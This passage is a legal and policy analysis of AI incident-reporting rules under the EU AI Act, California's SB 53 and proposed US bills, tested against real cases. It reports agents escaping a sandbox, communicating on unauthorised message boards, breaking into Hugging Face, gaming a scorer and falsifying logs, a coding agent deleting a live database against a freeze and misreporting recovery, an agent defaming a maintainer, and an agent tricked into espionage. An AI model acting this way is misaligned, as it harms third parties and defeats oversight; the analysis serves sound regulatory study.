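The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the response so far, and any recommendations for the authorities. Signatories then update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of root causes and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss can therefore appear in a report about something else, but companies don't have to report a near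 miss on its own.

The Code also lets a signatory cover several similar serious incidents in one report. Each incident must still be serious by itself, so many mild harms do not add up to a serious incident.

#### Cybersecurity breaches without further harm

Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, even though the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority over any competing reading, so a company could argue that it need not report a theft of model weights until the theft leads to one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). But the five-day deadline would then have very little purpose, since a breach that killed someone or destroyed property would already fall under another line of the table.

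The AI Office takes the opposite view. In the European Commission's guidelines, it reads the reporting duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and lists the four outcomes separately. On that reading, a breach alone is reportable, and this is also the better reading of the Code.

The Code treats every case of exfiltration as a serious breach, and defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. If a developer's weights were stolen and nobody was injured, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office but would not have to tell California.

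An attack by a model on someone other than its developer is harder to classify. The Code covers breaches that the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to, which fits such an attack well. The guidelines' phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" fits less well, because it could mean only attacks on the developer. Lawyers and consultants disagree about how far the duty goes. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's notification to the AI Office.

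#### The reporting template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Companies submit the completed form through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document system.

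act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by a group of law firms, suggests that the form lacks a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems does have one. This is a small flaw, though it could make it harder for an official to tell whether a company is still investigating. A template also can't help with the earlier decision about whether to file. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

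### How the Commission reads "serious"

The most detailed official reading of the four outcomes is the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026. The draft applies to general-purpose models only by analogy, but it is still useful because the reporting duty for those models uses the same four outcomes.

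The European Commission borrows from the rules on medical devices to define serious harm to health. Such harm includes a life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and even a temporary impairment of a bodily function. A psychological illness is serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, so merely being upset would not qualify. Someone who could no longer work or look after themselves after weeks of delusional conversations with a chatbot would probably qualify, if a causal link were established.

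A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples include wrecked equipment that takes years to replace, contaminated water, and the permanent loss of essential records such as patient data. A six-hour blackout would not qualify if engineers restored the grid without lasting damage. If the company cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, it should send an initial report anyway.

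Property harm is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Whether the damage is permanent, the property's cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods also count. The draft does not say whether data is property, so a company whose coding agent wiped a customer's files would have to decide for itself.

The Commission reads the rights clause most narrowly. The word "serious" appears in the other three outcomes but not in this one, so a literal reading could make one unlawful rejection of one job applicant reportable. The draft instead limits the clause to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives three examples:

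- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, or who live in certain neighbourhoods;
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

The limit is meant to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action. But the draft is not entirely consistent. One of its examples of indirect harm is a person who is refused a loan because a credit system wrongly marked them as unreliable. The example illustrates causation, but one refused loan is not a large-scale infringement and would be reportable only if it also led to one of the other outcomes.

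Providers of some high-risk systems will have to report only rights infringements under Article 73. This applies to medical devices and to providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The European Commission applies the second exemption to AI used in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its example is software that decides where to cut power during a shortage and repeatedly cuts off poor areas because it uses a proxy for household income. For these systems, the infrastructure outcome in Article 3(49) would almost never require a report under Article 73.

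### What a company can check within days

Some terms in the definition refer to facts that a developer can look up. A developer should be able to tell from its access logs whether an outsider copied the weights, so a cybersecurity breach is the easiest reportable event to recognise, provided the company keeps good logs. It can also use its usage records to find out which model gave an answer, when, and often how many people received it.

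A death is just as definite, but the developer rarely has direct evidence of it and instead hears from a relative, a journalist or the police. Establishing serious harm to health usually requires a diagnosis, and conversation records may show distress without showing whether the user was hospitalised. Only the operator of a power station or water network is likely to know whether a disruption is irreversible. The developer can ask others about these facts and report what it has learned so far, so it can still meet a deadline with incomplete information.

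Applying the rights clause takes legal as well as factual analysis. Suppose a developer finds during a routine check that its model ranks CVs with foreign-sounding names lower than identical CVs with local ones. It can measure the gap in an afternoon. Before deciding whether to report, it also has to settle whether EU or national equality law forbids this practice, a question that can take courts years. It then has to settle whether that law counts as an obligation under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights, whether any employer relied on the rankings, and whether the effect was "large scale".

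The Code's "reasonable likelihood" standard doesn't remove this problem, because it applies only to the causal link between the model and the infringement and leaves open how sure a company must be that an infringement occurred.

DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in Article 3(49) as undefined or vague, and reports broad industry criticism of the resulting confusion. The criticism applies most strongly to the rights clause. A cautious company could report every suspected case of bias, while a less cautious one could wait for a court ruling and report almost nothing, and both could defend their reading. If that happened, the AI Office would learn more about how companies interpret the clause than about their models.

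The reply is that precise wording would miss harms that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the Act. The European Commission's code similarly calls for its own terms to be interpreted according to their purpose, so that they remain "effective, relevant, and future-proof". Suppose a companion chatbot began telling employers which of their staff had discussed joining a union. This could severely harm privacy and freedom of association without physically hurting anyone or damaging property. Of the four outcomes, only the rights clause would be likely to cover it (the company might also owe a notice under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law). California's closed list of triggers does not cover such a case.

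That reply justifies keeping the clause broad, but it doesn't solve the timing problem. A broad clause captures an unforeseen harm only if the company recognises it as an infringement within about two weeks. A company in doubt may also worry about how regulators will use its report. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

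The "large scale" test makes early reporting even less likely. Evidence of discrimination or intrusion usually starts with a handful of complaints, and a company that has seen only those can reasonably say it doesn't yet know the scale. More examples from the Commission would help, particularly ones that don't concern discrimination, since all three of its main examples do. Until it provides them, many past failures that affected people's rights will be open to dispute under this clause, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

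## Were failures during testing and internal use reportable?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

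OpenAI answered that question five days later. Its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability, which the company ran without its usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity. The test took place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents responsible were mainly copies of a research model the company never intended to release. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They got out of the sandbox and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had told them to do. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part.

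The dates matter because reporting deadlines run from what a company knows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents caused, and closes some of the gaps. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board. |
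| 10 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

### California's deception trigger

SB 53 was in force throughout, and its reporting duty extends to internal use. OpenAI has said only that the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its exact training compute is unknown. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the weights and loss-of-control triggers, and the damage was far below the catastrophe thresholds. That leaves the deception trigger. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each of its conditions and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.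 They read Illinois's definition as identical too, so the same analysis would apply there and in New York once those laws take effect.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about deceiving the developer might be met, since the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July outsiders didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

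Better evidence arrived in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. In Redwood's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had worked for days on tricking the test's scorer into accepting their cheats, "including trying to tamper with logs". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

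Developers rely on logs to monitor their models, so this evidence makes deception much easier to argue. But the trigger requires a model to subvert its developer's "controls or monitoring", and an automated scorer that marks answers is arguably neither.

SB 53 excludes behavior that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading is better. The words "this behavior" in the exclusion refer to deceptive techniques, while OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive their developer or attack a real company. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that any test of maximum hacking ability invites rule-breaking, but that argument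 would extend the exclusion to almost anything a model did during a difficult test.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to meet. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

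There is also a good argument that the incident was reportable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both within a few days. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It would be awkward for the company to claim that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

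OpenAI could still argue that the wording doesn't cover this incident. The model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so a lawyer could concede that the break-in was alarming but deny that the falsified logs demonstrated that risk.

Arnold and Llerena object to the whole design because a company has to determine whether an event involved deception and whether it increased catastrophic risk before it owes a report. Often the company can't know either until someone has investigated, and the report might have prompted that investigation.

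California officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later told the site that the law is not meant to capture all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The office's view carries weight because it receives the reports. But Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs, and neither statement addresses the conditions of the deception trigger individually.

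It is therefore arguable whether SB 53 would have required a report. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August, and a fair back-test can use only what the company knew by then. OpenAI held the logs, so much depends on when its staff noticed the false entries. Without a report, the state would have missed little detail, because the short report that SB 53 requires could have contained far less than OpenAI later published voluntarily.

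### Loss of control under the FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable, even if no one is injured. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies under the broad reading of "loss of control", which covers any model that leaves the environment meant to contain it.

That reading would also have required a much earlier report. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May. With 72 hours to report, the company would have had to notify the government by about the start of June, nearly six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant, so a court might have to decide whether one team's observations count as the company's knowledge. The bill's deadline runs from facts that support a reasonable belief, which makes it harder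 for a company to argue that the relevant people did not know.

On the narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop or correct its model. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, as soon as its investigation started. Its August account also refers to capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests that the company did not think such a loss had occurred.

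OpenAI had already tried to close the gaps in early July, but the agents were back on the internet the same day it finished rebuilding the affected service. They then operated for 11 days without the security team realising, so the company's ability to stop them was of little use during that time. The breach would therefore probably be reportable even on the narrow reading, and "captured" is the better verdict.

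The two readings differ more clearly in a smaller case. The day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to KQED, the company paused the model. This escape would be reportable under the broad reading but probably not under the narrow one, since OpenAI could evidently still stop the model.

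### The EU definition

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers and policy analysts still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, because they disagree about the harm and about whether the Act applies to a model that was never released.

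Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably produced none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). It killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. It comes a little closer to meeting the rights clause, because the agents obtained a limited amount of private data. If that included personal data, the breach might have infringed EU data protection law, but the Commission's draft "large scale" test would still be hard to meet.

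The Commission's non-binding guidelines provide a better argument for a duty to report, because serious cybersecurity breaches also count as reportable under them. The breach qualifies even if the guidelines cover only attacks on the developer, because the agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the company would have had five days to report.

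The objection about unreleased models is more serious. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* similarly points out that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the breach was never placed on the market.

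MLex (2026) reported that the exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The wording suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to test the model in real-world conditions. However, it would be strange for the rules to cover deliberate tests on real systems but not accidental ones.

The case is simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose copies repeated one of the intrusion techniques and moved some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market by then, a model covered by Article 55 contributed to the breach. The research model might also be covered if OpenAI built it from the same original training run as a released model, because the Commission treats such versions as one model. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether it did.

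Herbosch and a co-author, Hannes Bastians, argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the agents had all been copies of an unreleased model and had left OpenAI's own network alone, the attack on Hugging Face could have been just as bad, but the two best arguments for a duty to report it would not have applied.

It is arguable whether the EU Act required a report of the Hugging Face breach, but it probably did, because the authority that enforces the Act counts cybersecurity breaches as reportable. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also thinks the breach fits the Act. Hennis believes OpenAI may not have had to report a separate incident, involving the German wiki.

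### The wiki edits

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had written to several public websites, including the wiki, and used them to exchange messages. Two days later a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report. Regnier did not say when it had arrived or which provision it came under.

Hennis compared the episode with the four outcomes and found that only property harm was arguable. Hennis wrote that a nearly dormant website full of agents' messages is "a long way from" serious harm to property, and TNW adds that nothing was stolen. The Commission's reading on cybersecurity breaches also does little to make the episode reportable, since visitors are generally meant to edit a wiki, unless the agents got past some restriction. The question about unreleased models may arise here too, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission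 has addressed it publicly. A report exists, although the EU definition did not capture this case.

Hennis attributes the filing partly to a clause in the Code of Practice under which reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Such an event fits more naturally under the Code's three references to near misses, which it treats as a reason to reassess a company's safety framework, a reason to update the company's report on a model, and a source for identifying new risks. A signatory should therefore take an episode like this into account internally, even if it never has to send the AI Office a separate report.

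SB 53 also missed the wiki edits, according to Mission Local. The edits injured nobody, and the deception trigger fits poorly because a public website is an odd place to hide something from a developer (though it is outside the logs the developer would normally check) and messages on a wiki do not alone show increased catastrophic risk. Whether the FRONTIER Act would cover the edits depends on how "loss of control" is read. The broad reading would cover agents that reached outside websites against OpenAI's intentions, but the narrow one probably would not.

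This miss matters more than the small amount of damage suggests. The agents used the wiki in the spring, around the time other OpenAI agents began communicating through the company's internal software. OpenAI later described unauthorised message boards as "at the heart" of the Hugging Face incident. The boards let agents on separate tasks share their discoveries. About 1,200 agents found the internal board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A report on the wiki could have warned officials about this behaviour before it contributed to a break-in.

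### The visa applications

During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the practice environments had failed to load and the forms went to the real website. The agents submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and officials had processed none of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, reported that the agents also tried to get into other government websites and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

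SB 53 did not cover this case. Its deception trigger covers only deception of the developer, and the false information went to the State Department and the police. No one suffered a bodily injury. The EU definition did not cover the case either, because 20 unprocessed forms and a false tip led to none of the four outcomes it lists.

It is less certain whether the FRONTIER Act would have required a report. An agent that fills in a visa form because that was its task is doing roughly what the tester wanted, but on the wrong website. Calling that a loss of control stretches even the broad reading. The attempts to enter other government sites are easier to describe as a loss of control, so the case as a whole is arguable.

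The homicide tip shows how much luck affects whether a failure is reportable. If the police had sent armed officers to an address and someone had been shot, the agent's behavior would have been the same, but the death or serious injury could have made the event a serious incident under the EU definition, which covers indirect harm. California's loss-of-control trigger might also have applied.

According to Cross, the White House responded to the case by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, and called this "not optional". The demand would easily cover stray visa applications. Taken literally, it would also cover an agent that opened one file it had been told to ignore. Without a definition of "unauthorised", two companies could comply in good faith and report very different things.

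### Why the definitions fit internal use badly

Legislators wrote most of these definitions expecting that a company would release a product, the product would hurt someone, and the company would tell the authorities. Arnold and Llerena argue that this sequence suits frontier models poorly, because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else gets them, often with fewer safeguards. They expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies use AI in their own research. A reporting duty that begins with release or injury therefore starts after the period when officials know least about what a model can do.

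Internal failures are also hard for outsiders to trace. Users of a public chatbot can save a conversation and show it to a journalist. Hugging Face detected the attack, studied it closely and reported it to law enforcement, but could not identify the developer. Only OpenAI could make that connection. A report from the victim of an escaped model is useful, but it can't replace one from the company running the test.

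Even the developer may not know that a failure happened during testing. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and only then found three cases in which its models had hacked outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never checks its old tests has no deadline for reporting what happened in them. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on the tests in which its agents breached Hugging Face. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

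When an outside laboratory runs a test, it may learn of a failure before the developer does, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during such a test.

### Should behaviour during tests be exempt?

There is a good reason to exempt behaviour that a test was built to produce. Safety testers try to make models lie, hack and resist shutdown, and a successful test often ends with a model doing so. If each such result were reportable, a company that tested thoroughly would file thousands of reports and look far more dangerous than one that hardly tested, so some companies would test less.

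It is hard to decide how much the exemption should cover. KQED described a case in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model succeeded, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The escape was the purpose of the test, so officials would learn little from it about whether the developer has its model under control. Unexpected results, such as the model's additional step, are the most worth reporting.

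SB 53's wording makes this distinction fairly well, because it exempts only the behaviour the test was designed to elicit. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, is much less precise. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill would require reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). OpenAI's hacking evaluation was a structured test, so the rule would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, even though the sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill. The bill's draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the mismatch.

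Even the narrower exemption leaves a company some room to avoid reporting, because the company writes the description of its own test. A developer could describe every evaluation as a search for "any unsafe behaviour" and then claim that it had been looking for whatever happened. An exemption that ends at the boundary of the test environment is harder to abuse. It would not cover effects on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, whatever the tester was looking for.

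### Periodic summaries of internal risk

The state might also learn about internal failures from the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires from large frontier developers. These are normally due every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it notifies Cal OES in writing, according to the statutory text on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

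Periodic reports suit some internal risks better than incident reports. When OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent as training went on. No single message or cheat would have been a critical safety incident, but a quarterly summary could have shown the rise. Arnold and Llerena also favour regular reports for unreleased models. They cite METR's argument that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a release.

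But the summaries are a weak substitute for incident reports. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that has not assessed a danger has nothing to summarise. OpenAI's team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the company had not yet understood what it meant for containment. A summary written at the end of June could easily have left it out. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a duty to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them rewards companies for assessing less, or with less rigour.

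Quarterly reporting is also slow. The agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after regaining internet access, and a quarterly summary might not have reached the state until weeks or months later. Officials may also be unable to pass on what they learn, because some state laws restrict sharing information from internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena find this restriction hard to understand, since the federal government would usually lead on a national security risk, and a warning "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" is of little use to it.

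## Would mishaps and misuse of deployed agents have been reported?

When a company releases an agent, customers let it act in their databases, accounts and code. If it goes wrong, it tends to harm data, finances or reputations, and the evidence is split between several parties. The developer, which trained the model, may keep a copy of what customers sent it. The deployer, a company that builds a product on the model, chose which tools the agent can use. The user wrote the instructions and often sees the damage first. In an internal test, like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped, one company holds nearly all of this evidence.

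According to Matias and Zhang, people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for agents by early 2026, and about half of the downloaded agents were meant to run in unconstrained environments.

### Who knew what, and when

Replit sells a coding agent to people who want software without writing it themselves. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with the agent when it deleted the app's live database. He had ordered a code freeze, with eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database,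 called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

Replit seems to have learned of the deletion from Lemkin's public complaint on 18 July. Its chief executive's reply began "We saw Jason's post", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Within 72 hours the company had announced that it would separate test databases from live ones. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also questions whether a pet project's database should be called "production". Anthropic may have stored the models' inputs and outputs, but it had no obvious reason to look at them before the story broke.

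In the espionage case, the developer found out first. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on other organisations. The company said it noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent. The hackers targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. They got the model to comply by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions but would have had to rely on the victims to judge how important the stolen information was.

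In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes how he learned of an AI agent's failure by reading a post it had published about him. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a code change, and he closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and mixed details of his work with invented ones. He thinks the attack did him little damage, partly because he answered it the same day, but would work on somebody less prepared.

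The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the agent a social experiment and denied telling it to attack anyone. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Shambaugh reports that the operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent stayed online for six days after publishing the post. Neither the operator's name nor the model that wrote the post has been made public.

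### Loss of control without an injury

The Replit incident, in which an agent wiped a live database during a code freeze, would not have met SB 53's loss-of-control trigger, which requires "death or bodily injury". A court could accept that the agent was out of control, but it would still have to find that someone was injured. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws.

The agent's false claim about recovery doesn't meet the deception trigger, because it misled a customer, not the model's developer. It may also have been a wrong guess rather than deception, since SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

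Replit is probably also the wrong company, since nothing suggests that it trains models above 10^26 operations. Anthropic is a better candidate, although it is unclear whether either of the two Claude models passed that threshold. An amendment that covered lost data would therefore not necessarily have produced a report. (SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so neither the deletion nor the espionage campaign could have led to an actual filing in California.)

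Two days before Lemkin's post, a California legislative committee was considering a draft of SB 53 that counted loss of control if it damaged "rights in money or property". Under that draft, one could have argued that the case qualified, assuming the model was large enough. The wider definition in the Labor Code, which Gomez and colleagues use when they discuss SB 53, would not have covered it, because that definition mentions property only in connection with model weights.

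The proposed FRONTIER Act does not require an injury for loss of control to be reportable, so whether the Replit incident would have qualified depends on what "control" means. Replit's agent never left its environment, and Replit had given it direct access to the live database, which was also the test database. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and SaaStr says Replit's design gave customers no way to enforce a freeze.

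This incident is better classified as missed. A lawyer could argue that an agent that ignores eleven warnings has escaped its user's control, but under that reading a developer would have to report to the federal government whenever a coding agent edited a file against instructions. It is hard to believe that the bill's sponsors meant that.

### Is a deleted database harmed property?

The EU definition comes closer to covering Lemkin's loss because it includes serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle whether data is property, and even if it is, the draft's tests fit a database badly. The database met one test, since it was unusable for its intended purpose while the data was gone. Another test, whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price, makes little sense for a database nobody had bought. The test of whether the damage is permanent counts against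 a report, because Fortune had reported by 23 July that Lemkin had the data back, well within the fifteen days allowed for reporting property harm.

Other EU law offers some support to both sides. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes companies liable for destroyed or corrupted data, which shows that EU legislators accept data loss as damage. But the directive lists data separately from property, which would have been unnecessary if "property" already included data. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, which would probably include Lemkin's records of executives and companies.

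The argument for counting data as property gets stronger as the loss gets worse. Suppose an agent wiped an accountant's only copy of ten years of client files and the firm had to close. The accountant would have lost far more than in a fire that burned the office furniture, so it would be odd to count only the fire as serious harm to property. A permanent loss like that would arguably be reportable, but Lemkin's would not, because his data was recovered.

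The same mistake might be reportable under the infrastructure outcome if the customer were a hospital. The Commission's draft counts the permanent loss of patient data as irreversible disruption, so an agent's deletion of a hospital's records and their backups could meet the definition whether or not data counts as property.

Someone would still need a legal duty to report the incident. Article 73 doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, because coding is not among the Act's high-risk uses. Article 55 would put the duty on Anthropic as the provider of the models, although Replit chose the permissions, ran the shared database and held the backups. Anthropic could submit an incomplete first report, but it would need Replit's cooperation to complete it. Anthropic also has until August 2027 to comply for both Claude models, because they reached the market before August 2025.

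### Does misuse count as an incident?

During the espionage campaign, Claude Code did what its users asked after they lied about the reason, so it did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. The campaign counts as an incident only if the definition covers how a model is used as well as how it fails.

Misuse can count as an incident under the OECD's definition, which refers to the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts this wording for agents. The EU Act is less clear, but the better reading is that misuse can count there too. Article 3(49) refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" without mentioning use, and nearly all the Commission's examples of incidents are failures. But Recital 115 mentions a model's "use", and the draft guidance covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. By 2025 any developer of a coding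 agent could foresee that hackers would try to use it.

But to be reportable, the campaign must also have led to a harmful outcome, and the case for that is weaker. It isn't known to have injured anyone, shut anything down or destroyed property. Espionage is particularly unlikely to meet the infrastructure outcome, because spies try not to alert their victims. The rights clause might apply if the hackers took personal data on a large scale, but only the victims could establish that.

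The remaining ground for reporting is the Commission's view that a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable by itself. The Code of Practice's wording on breaches fits the campaign well, but the guidelines' phrase "related to the model" may cover only attacks on the developer. OpenAI's agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, whereas GTG-1002 attacked other organisations and, as far as anyone has said, did not attack Anthropic's systems. It is therefore arguable whether the EU rules would have required a report, because "related to" can be read either way.

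If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, Anthropic's first report would have been due about halfway through its ten-day investigation. Anthropic could have told the AI Office that a state-backed group was using an agent to break into companies, but probably not how many. Officials would still have learned of the attacks about two months before the public did.

California's definition does allow for misuse, but only within catastrophic risk, where helping someone build a biological weapon is one of the listed acts. None of the triggers fits the espionage:

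- The hackers used the model through the product and did not take its weights.
- The people giving it instructions were in control of it.
- They deceived the model, whereas the deception trigger requires the model to deceive its developer.
- Nobody has suggested that the intrusions came near the catastrophe figures, and copying a file leaves the owner with the original.

The campaign's harm was too small to meet the reporting threshold, whether or not four to six human decisions amount to "meaningful human oversight" of a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act keeps the same figures, so it would also miss the campaign, unless a court treated a developer's failure to stop a hostile user as a loss of control.

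Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria and reached the opposite result, that the campaign triggered immediate escalation. Their criterion for immediate escalation covers help with mass-casualty weapons, theft of model weights and loss of developer control, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Only loss of control plausibly fits a hacking campaign, so they seem to use the term more broadly than the statutes do. Part of their reason for acting before harm is confirmed is that no single party can see both the danger and its result. That was true here, since Anthropic could read the instructions but the damaged networks belonged to the victims.

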